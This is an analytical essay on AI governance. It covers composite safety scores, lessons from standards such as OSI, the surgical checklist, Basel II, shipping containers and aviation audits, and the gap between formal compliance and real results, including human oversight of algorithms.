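A single safety score has to combine measures that people value differently. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that a weighted average can hide a critical failure. Suppose a score averages five equally important qualities. System A gets 100 on four of them and 0 on security, while system B gets 75 on all five. A averages 80 and B averages 75, so A ranks higher despite its 0 on security. Similar cases exist for any set of weights. The paper sensibly recommends using such a score only to rank systems that have already met the minimum on each critical quality.

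*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this problem with a "Composite Trust Score" for AI agents. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines ten measures, with security counting for 8%. An agent with a zero for security and perfect marks on everything else would otherwise get 92, so *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 if security, or either of two other measures, is 29.9 or below.

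The cap catches the worst cases but creates an odd jump in the total score. With perfect marks elsewhere, an agent with 29.9 for security gets a total of 30, while one with 30 for security gets 94.4. The cap also leaves out alignment, which here means how well the model reasons about harmful requests, so an agent could get zero for alignment and still score 90. Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated the weights against evidence. More data could show which weights best predict a particular harm, but people would still have to decide how much a privacy breach matters compared with a failed booking.

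*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) shows readers more of these choices. Its dashboard grades 18 models on 19 sets of test questions about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Users can switch from a model's average result to one based on its worst answer to each question. Switching lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points and changed some rankings. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50.

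Another control lets the user decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a capability score and w is the weight the user gives to capability. A capable model with s = 80 and c = 60 beats a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20 by 80 to 60 when w = 0, but loses by about 57 to 69 when w = 0.5. The ranking reverses because the user's view of what makes a model risky has changed, while the test results have stayed the same.

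In a small survey, 20 of 21 users said they understood what the dashboard's score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The true numbers could be lower because users were judging their own understanding.

### When a technical fix works

Some technical fixes work very well. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularised the phrase "technological fix" in 1966, argued that building something is often easier than persuading millions of people to behave differently. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* notes that he wanted quick fixes at least to relieve urgent problems while people worked out fuller solutions. A fix can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't resolve the deeper dispute.

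Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offered three rules for recognising promising cases in *Nature* in 2008. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, sets them out with vaccination as the model:

1. **The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution.** A vaccine protects the person who receives it even if the clinic is badly run in other ways.
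2. **People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria.** The United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and none in 2000.
3. **Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.** Vaccine researchers have had one for more than two centuries.

Vaccination has always had opponents, but people who disagree about much else can agree that a child has not caught polio. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read, where no method has become dominant despite a century of research. They argue that progress is much harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives and organisations. Most AI governance frameworks have to work this way. A risk-management standard is more like a method of teaching reading than a vaccine, because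 its effect depends on what each organisation does with it.

Some rules suit software much better than others. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore that turns building regulations into code for checking digital building designs. Once a regulation sets the width of a corridor, people can usually agree on whether a design meets it, even if they dispute what the width should be.

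*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) proposes an AI safeguard that partly meets the three rules. The software sits between an AI agent and its tools, and checks each action and reply against some requirements of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. If an agent tries to send a customer's address to an advertiser without her consent, the software can block the message.

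For consent, the safeguard does well on the first rule. It stops the forbidden action directly, without relying on staff training, provided that the consent records are correct and the agent has no other way to send the data. It also does well on the second because an inspector could plant a test record marked "no consent" and see whether the agent shares it. On the third, programmers have long used software that checks another program's actions as it runs, but methods for recognising personal data in free conversation are less established. Kahani and colleagues tested the safeguard on four case studies, including with prompts designed to provoke violations. These tests are a start but provide little evidence of how it would perform in a large company.

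The same safeguard covers data minimisation, the requirement to use no more personal data than necessary. It does worse on the second rule here, because a bank and a loan applicant may disagree about whether the bank needs six months of her spending records. A regulator could settle this for one kind of loan by listing the records a bank may request, and the software could enforce the list. But the regulator would have to decide what belonged on the list, and would probably need a different one for mortgages.

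## When one standard works everywhere and when it does not

Some standards work unchanged for very different uses. A standard shipping container can carry coffee or televisions, and ships, trains and lorries in almost every country can move it.

Timmermans and Epstein (2010) distinguish four kinds of standard in *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*. Design standards fix a product's features, terminological standards fix what words mean, performance standards set a result, and procedural standards list steps to follow. They argue that procedural standards are especially hard to keep uniform because people have to fit the steps to their own work. Most AI management frameworks are procedural.

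### OSI, the official network standard

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data. British representatives asked ISO in 1977 to write common rules for connecting them, and the project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). *OSI*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the historian Andrew Russell, describes how the project won the support of computer makers, telephone companies and governments but still lost to TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet.

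OSI divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to e-mail at the top, so that separate committees could work on each. Every proposal had to pass through four stages before it became a standard. Any interested party could take part, including IBM, which sold its own network system and steered the talks to suit its business. Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path for each exchange, as in a phone call, while computer scientists wanted each small packet of data to travel separately. The committees included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

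Governments backed OSI while much of it was still unfinished. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to use it in all computers they bought after August 1990. A year later Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

TCP/IP had government help too, so the market was only partly responsible for its success. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems. In January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol, which forced its contractors to switch. But ARPA was imposing working software on a small community it funded. The internet protocols were also free, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO.

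Chiappa (2013), who was involved in these events, found Russell's history accurate but thought it put too much weight on committees. TCP/IP had a head start in users, so network effects favoured it whether or not it was the better design. The same effects later held back a new version of the Internet Protocol, which the internet's own engineers defined in 1996 and which carried only about 1% of traffic by 2013.

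Russell also describes internet engineers in 1992 angrily rejecting a protocol because it came from OSI. Crocker (2013), who sat on the internet's standards steering group, disputes that explanation. In his account, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leadership chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. If he is right, the engineers were mainly defending their practice of evaluating a standard before adopting it.

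### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, known allergies and the number of sponges used. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

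Besides handing out the list, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told the hospitals where their care had fallen short, and staff adapted the list to their own routines and received training.

The study had no control group, and the reason for the improvement varied or was unclear. In one lower-income hospital, wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, probably because the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. But in one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams had already taken all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Better communication might explain the fall, or staff may have tried harder because they knew they were in a study.

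Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the list. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are compatible with the odds of death falling by up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

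One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals filled in the checklist without changing how they worked. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special educational programme or other intervention.

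*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a debate about this between researchers from the two studies. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme, while deaths among patients who did not have operations showed no similar change. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme. David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals that finish a voluntary programme differ in many ways from those that don't, and that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect on mortality.

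Haynes and Gawande also objected that the Ontario study included many minor procedures, such as eye surgery, in which patients rarely die. This objection is weak because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients alone fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, which is close to the overall figure. The remaining explanations are poor implementation, bias in the more favourable studies, or some of both. *Safety of surgery*, a review of the combined evidence, found that published meta-analyses agree on a benefit but rated confidence in them "critically low".

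Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from the training that comes with it. A regulator who mandates the checklist without the training should therefore expect results closer to Ontario's.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50, so it needs €4 of capital.

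At first the committee set a handful of weights itself. Banks responded by moving into assets that were riskier than their weights implied. In 1996 the committee began letting large banks calculate weights with their own models, and it allowed this much more widely under the Basel II agreement of 2004. In *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, Haldane (2013) estimated that the number of weights at a large bank rose from five to hundreds of thousands or even millions.

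Supervisors later gave British banks identical imaginary portfolios and found that their risk weights differed by a factor of three to five. Under the 8% rule, a bank that gives €1 billion of loans a risk weight of 20% needs €16 million of capital, while one that gives them a weight of 60% needs €48 million. *Variability in risk-weighted assets* (Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues, 2020) reports differences of more than 600% at the extremes for the same corporate loans. Banks that followed the same rule and reported the same capital ratio could therefore have very different levels of safety.

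Some of this could be honest disagreement, since the models relied on only a few years of data. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) separates disagreement from self-interest by comparing loans at German banks, which moved their loans to the new system gradually. During the transition, a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk affected its capital for some loans but not for others. For the same firm in the same year, banks estimated a 22 to 29% lower chance of default where the estimate affected their capital. They charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the risk.

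The banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered the numbers. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives and that the models then became less accurate, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

Going back to a few fixed weights would also have drawbacks. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*, from the Bank of England, found evidence that Basel II may have reduced British banks' incentives to make riskier mortgage loans. In 2017 the Basel Committee combined the two methods. A large bank can still use its own models, but its risk-weighted total cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under the committee's standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give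 50, the bank must use 72.5. Bastos e Santos and colleagues found that this floor helps reduce excessive differences between banks.

### The shipping container

In the early 1950s, dockers loaded most cargo piece by piece. In 1956, Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, shipped 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006), loading the boxes cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo.

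Other companies copied the idea but used different sizes. McLean's boxes were 35 feet long, while those of Matson, a Pacific shipping line, were 24 feet. American and international committees argued through the 1960s before settling on sizes such as 20 and 40 feet, and on a common steel fitting at each corner for cranes and lorries to grip. Like OSI's committees, they were slow and made compromises, but they were standardising something that already worked. A company with an odd-sized box also had an obvious reason to change.

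Even this standard needed a lot of local work. Ports had to buy cranes and rebuild their docks, and many dockers lost their jobs. Timmermans and Epstein give the volt as a smaller example. To keep it the same everywhere, technicians carried reference cells between laboratories by hand and let them settle for up to four weeks before using them.

Standard containers make cargo easy to move, but the standard covers only the box, so it does not ensure that shippers declare the weight of the contents accurately. When the container ship MSC Napoli broke down in a storm in 2007, British investigators weighed about 660 of its containers. A fifth were more than 3 tonnes heavier or lighter than declared. Since 2016, international rules have required shippers to verify the weight of each packed container before a ship loads it.

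### How aviation audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. A state that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. This makes the system flexible and lets other states see the exceptions.

Each state licenses its own airlines and pilots. Since 1999, ICAO has audited the states rather than inspecting airlines itself. Its auditors work through several hundred set questions about a state's laws, the training of its inspectors, whether they carry out inspections, and whether the state corrects the problems they find. The main score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. If auditors find a serious danger and the state does not correct it in time, ICAO publishes a warning.

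The penalties come from other governments. ICAO published a warning about Thailand in June 2015, after finding that the country had not properly certified its airlines. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating that December, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

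Flying has become much safer since the audits began, though better aircraft and training would have reduced accidents anyway. The Thai case is stronger evidence that the audits can change what a government does. ICAO's auditors found a specific weakness, and Thailand had to repair its inspection system before ICAO lifted the warning.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that could help one standard work in many places: a stable object, an agreed measure of success, fast feedback, little dependence on local skill, and an incentive to comply.

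| | Stable object | Agreed measure | Fast feedback | Little dependence on local skill | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | No | Partly | No | Partly | Weak once a free rival existed |
| Surgical checklist | Yes | Yes | Not within one hospital | No | Stronger for completing the form than for using it well |
| Basel II | No | Partly | No | No | Strong, but rewarded low estimates of risk |
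| Shipping container | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Strong |
| Aviation rules | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | Strong |

The checklist entry on feedback reflects that hospital staff could not have learned from their own results whether the checklist worked, even though they knew within weeks whether a patient had died. The typical Ontario hospital did about 650 operations in three months, and at a death rate of 0.71% about five patients would die. If the checklist halved the risk, two or three would die instead, and differences of that size often happen by chance.

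A universal standard can succeed even when it depends heavily on local skill, as in aviation, if someone pays to build that skill and someone else checks it. ICAO's standards cover the training of pilots and inspectors, and its auditors check whether states have enough competent people. Ontario's mandate, by contrast, required hospitals to report their use of the surgical safety checklist but not to train their teams.

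TCP/IP also succeeded while computer networks were changing quickly. Its designers standardised little more than how data gets from one machine to another, which left programmers free to invent the web and video calls later. The container committees likewise standardised the outside of the box and left the inside to the shipper. Part of an object may be stable enough to standardise even when the whole is not. Making the standard looser everywhere is riskier. Timmermans and Epstein find that adaptable standards often work better than rigid ones, but they also describe how the operating system UNIX split into so many versions that it lost its promise of compatibility.

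An incentive helps only if it rewards the intended result. Basel II strongly encouraged banks to use its models, but it gave them just as much reason to make those models understate risk.

These conditions are more useful as questions to ask before a government makes one text apply everywhere, because five cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove that any condition is necessary.

### Which conditions hold for AI

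Model security means protecting a model's parameters from theft. A common standard suits it fairly well, because the parameters are files on computers whatever the model does, and developers and governments agree that thieves should not get them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, describes five general levels of protection and 38 ways of attacking a model. The main weakness is poor feedback, since a company may not notice a theft. It can hire people to try to break in, which gives faster feedback but only about the attacks they try. Companies also have a reason to protect a valuable product, but probably not enough to defend it against a foreign intelligence service. None of this applies to developers who publish their parameters.

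A short common form for incident reports could stay the same even though the incidents will change, because regulators everywhere need to know what happened, when, which system was involved and who was harmed. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, since a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Companies also have little incentive to report failures, because doing so may lead to a lawsuit. American aviation adopted a partial solution in 1976. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their reports in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI scheme could copy this for near misses, while keeping mandatory reports and penalties for serious harm.

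Hiring tools meet few of the conditions. Warehouse workers and accountants need different skills, and people disagree about which measure of fairness to use. Employers can't see how the people they rejected would have performed, so they may never find out that a tool turns away good applicants. New York City's law also gives employers little reason to choose a better tool, because they can comply while publishing a bad result. Common rules could still require employers to keep records in one format and tell applicants about the tool, but a single worldwide test of fairness is much less promising.

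A single standard works only partly for medical devices. Software that looks for bleeding in brain scans has a fairly stable task, and doctors can usually establish later whether a patient was bleeding. Its maker has a strong incentive to comply because it generally needs a regulator's approval to sell the product. But performance can vary between hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program, which regulators had not approved as a medical device, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and did considerably worse than its maker had reported. A common approval process makes sense for medical devices, but hospitals should also test them on their own patients.

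Medical software, unlike a scalpel, can change after it is approved. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers describe future changes, and how they will test them, when they first apply for approval. This works for changes the maker can predict, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model that its developer replaces every few months.

### One set of rules or many

Governments disagree about whether AI needs more central governance. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that hopes of a coherent global system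 ended in 2025. It predicts that governance will develop where people use AI, such as in banks, laboratories and hospitals.

The argument for letting each country set its own rules is strongest for hiring tools and medical software, whose effects mostly stay where the system is used, and much weaker for harm that crosses borders. If thieves copy a dangerous model from a country with poor security rules, people in countries with good rules are exposed too. Those countries have an interest in what the weakest regulator does, but they may have no say in it without an international agreement.

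Competition between countries is another reason for common rules. Each government may prefer strict rules everywhere, yet weaken its own a little to attract developers. The first Basel agreement was meant to stop bank regulators from competing in this way, but Haldane argues that the competition continued through the risk weights. Across 17 large banks, the average weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to under 40% in 2011, while the financial crisis showed that banks had been taking huge risks. Common rules cannot stop countries from competing to weaken them if countries can do so through lenient measurement.

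Separate rules also duplicate costs. Suppose each of twenty countries has its own requirements, and meeting one set costs a company $200,000. The total of $4 million is 40% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.04% for one that earns $10 billion. Large companies can therefore absorb the cost of separate rules more easily than small ones. Even without identical rules, countries could avoid much of the duplication by accepting each other's tests, as aviation regulators often do.

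But relying on another country's tests can spread that country's mistakes. American officials let Boeing do much of the safety checking of its 737 MAX airliner, and many other countries relied on the American approval. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash in March 2019, and the United States followed two days later, after most other countries had acted. It helped that several regulators could decide for themselves, even though they shared the same basic rules.

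Whether many regulators are safer than one depends on how the harm spreads. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If one warning is enough to protect everyone, the flaw gets through only when all five miss it, a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If one failure exposes everyone, the probability that the flaw gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Airliners were closer to the first case, because a warning in one country led others to act, while a stolen model is closer to the second, because a theft in one country can expose the rest.

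Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed these considerations using the history of other international bodies. A central body can be more efficient and have more political power, but it can also be slow to create and hard to change, as OSI's committees were. It may also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

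They also suggested watching whether separate institutions begin to organise themselves. New York did something like this in 2026 when it rewrote its law on advanced models to follow California's. The two states still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can meet both by using the shorter one. Such convergence is easier between two American states than between the United States and China.

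In *Learning from Difference* (2008), the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a more organised form of plural governance, which they call experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress. Local bodies then choose their own methods. In return, they must report their results and explain them to others trying different methods. The central and local bodies revise the goals, measures and methods based on what they learn, and repeat the process.

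The EU's water law requires member states to aim for "good" rivers and lakes, but their biologists assess water differently, so the states compare their methods to make "good" mean roughly the same thing in each country. AI regulators could do something similar by testing the same model separately and comparing their results. Basel's supervisors had banks assess identical portfolios and found differences that nobody could have seen in the banks' ordinary reports.

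Experimentalist governance requires someone to collect the results, compare them and press poor performers to improve, which distinguishes it from letting every country go its own way. Sabel and Zeitlin think it works best when nobody yet knows the right solution and no single participant can impose one. Both conditions seem true of AI. But participants may hide bad results, so they need a reason to cooperate, such as the threat of a stricter rule if they refuse. The method also relies on learning from mistakes, so it suits hiring software much better than the theft of a dangerous model, where nobody can recall every stolen copy.

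## Adopted on paper: the gap between rules, practice and results

Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in nearly every operation, but deaths barely fell. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without pausing to talk, while others may have followed the whole list and gained little from it. Both are forms of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result.

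The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished the two gaps in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Most earlier research concerned organisations that adopt a rule and don't follow it. Bromley and Powell argued that a second gap, between means and ends, had become more common and more important. In this case, an organisation follows its rule, often at some expense, but the rule does little for the goal. They thought that when it is hard to see whether an activity serves its goal, monitoring it makes organisations more complicated, keeps them constantly reforming, and often diverts resources from their main work.

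The gap between rules and practice needs a different remedy from the gap between practice and results. Suppose a bank's policy requires an employee to review every loan application its software rejects. If employees confirm the rejections without opening the files, an inspector can discover this from the logs. If they read every file but can't tell a wrong rejection from a right one, the logs will show no problem, and more inspections of the same kind will only confirm that the bank follows its policy.

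Both gaps can arise without bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under the same outside pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. A fine might correct a deliberate gap, but it would do little for an office that never received clear instructions.

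### When courts accept a procedure as proof

The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but contained little guidance on how employers should comply. Many employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what these measures did for workers and how courts treated the measures.

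Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court decisions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished three steps: a judge might only mention an employer's procedure, treat it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or defer to it by inferring fair treatment from its existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the worker had little clout, and when the judge had to assess the organisation without direct evidence of a discriminatory act.

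Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because employers' own ideas of compliance become part of the law that is supposed to govern them. A procedure may also be good evidence that an employer is fair when few employers have it, but it becomes weaker evidence as more adopt it. If 95% of fair employers and 90% of discriminating ones have a grievance procedure, finding one multiplies the odds that an employer is fair by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

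Judges have some reason to give employers credit for procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers a defence against certain claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the help available. The defence encourages employers to set up complaint systems, which help workers if someone acts on the complaints. Edelman's sample also leaves out the many disputes that employers settled, so it cannot show how many workers lost claims they should have won.

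Courts will face the same choice under AI laws like Texas's, which protects a company that substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. A judge could ask to see the framework documents or ask what the company found when it followed them.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies.

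The codes listed tasks but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. The association required no outside checks and had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members reduced pollution faster than other companies. It used a federal register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected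 for its size and industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. A second calculation, based on companies that joined or left during the period, found no significant effect of membership, but there were few such companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report steady progress while falling behind its competitors.

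King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used the programme as cover, since membership made good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. They also considered more innocent explanations, such as that members looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, better accounts for the fact that companies choose whether to join. For example, strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may make Dow Chemical more likely to join Responsible Care, but it does not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The study therefore uses the circumstances of a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. This works only if a cleaner process in New Jersey doesn't also make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, an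 assumption the study checked statistically.

Their study covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001, and found no sign that membership reduced pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9% higher than that of equivalent non-members. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining set a plant back roughly a year. Both studies used the number of employees as a stand-in for a plant's output, which could make a highly automated plant look dirtier than it was.

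Neither study measured whether members followed the codes. Some may have ignored them, while others may have done all the tasks and polluted as much as before because the tasks were undemanding. Outside inspectors would have helped with the first problem but not the second.

The industry has since changed the programme. The programme's defenders replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The two studies offer little evidence of how well the new version works. King and Lenox had pointed to nuclear power as a more successful model. That industry's own institute had twice shown the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

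### Why nobody can count violations of New York City's hiring law

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers about five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect and searched 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices it requires. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may use no automated tool, or may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may have emailed the notice to candidates or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Or it may be breaking the law, either because it doesn't know the law exists or because it has decided that publishing a bad audit result is too risky.

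The students' count of 18 published audits among 391 employers could reflect low or high compliance, depending on how many employers used a covered tool. If 40% did, 156 should have published an audit, and compliance was about 12%. If only 5% did, about 20 should have published one, and compliance was around 90%. The study introduces the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but cannot establish that any particular employer does not comply.

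The difficulty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, uses it to overrule other conclusions, or gives it more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could rent the same software to score applicants. If the first weights the score at 34% and an interview and a work sample at 33% each, it needs an audit. If the second weights the interview at 34% and the score at 33%, it doesn't. Applicants would see no difference, and few employers weigh candidates precisely enough for an inspector to check the figures.

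SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that drafts of the law covered most automated hiring tools until a late change narrowed the definition. A wider definition would have made more employers pay for an audit, but inspectors could have asked simply whether an employer used scoring software, which is fairly easy to answer. The city could also keep the narrow definition and require any employer using such software to state in writing why the law does not apply, so that someone could check whether the statement is true.

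Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has more reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, because publishing the figure could invite a discrimination claim. The penalty for not publishing is hard to predict. Fines start at $500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant. Using one tool on 200 applicants for 30 days might therefore cost $15,000 or $3 million.

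The state Comptroller's later compliance review, as DLA Piper describes it, covered only bias audits that companies had posted, so it provided no information about companies that had posted none.

Even full compliance would not show that the law reduces discrimination, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study and a published report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

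### Human oversight that misses the errors

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an AI system's decisions. An organisation can comply fully, with a trained employee at every screen, and still miss the system's mistakes.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the fullest case for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green's argument runs as follows:

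1. These policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly cannot. They tend to accept automated advice that is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often choose the wrong cases.
3. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend and shifts blame to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

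An agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review this evidence before the agency uses the algorithm.

Some of the evidence for the second step comes from Green's own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people online to predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial. People who saw a software score made worse predictions than the software alone and could not judge its accuracy. Seeing the score also tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, who have more experience and more at stake.

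Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Human reviewers are therefore most useful for tasks that people still do better than AI, and routine review may add less, or even do harm, as the systems improve.

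A system that makes 200 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes 4 errors a day. A reviewer who catches half of those leaves 2, but if the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 196 correct decisions, that adds about 6 new errors. The total is then about 8, twice as many as without review. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much worse than those it adds, as when a doctor orders a few unnecessary scans but finds two patients with bleeding in the brain.

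In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tried to specify what effective oversight would require. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, not by whether a reviewer is present. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must notice a bad output that the system presents as normal. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person overrules the system's errors and trusts its good answers often enough that the two together do better than either alone.

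An overseer needs to know when to act and have the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations must formally assign the job, train people for it, give them enough time and information, and make clear who is responsible for what. They warn that poor arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

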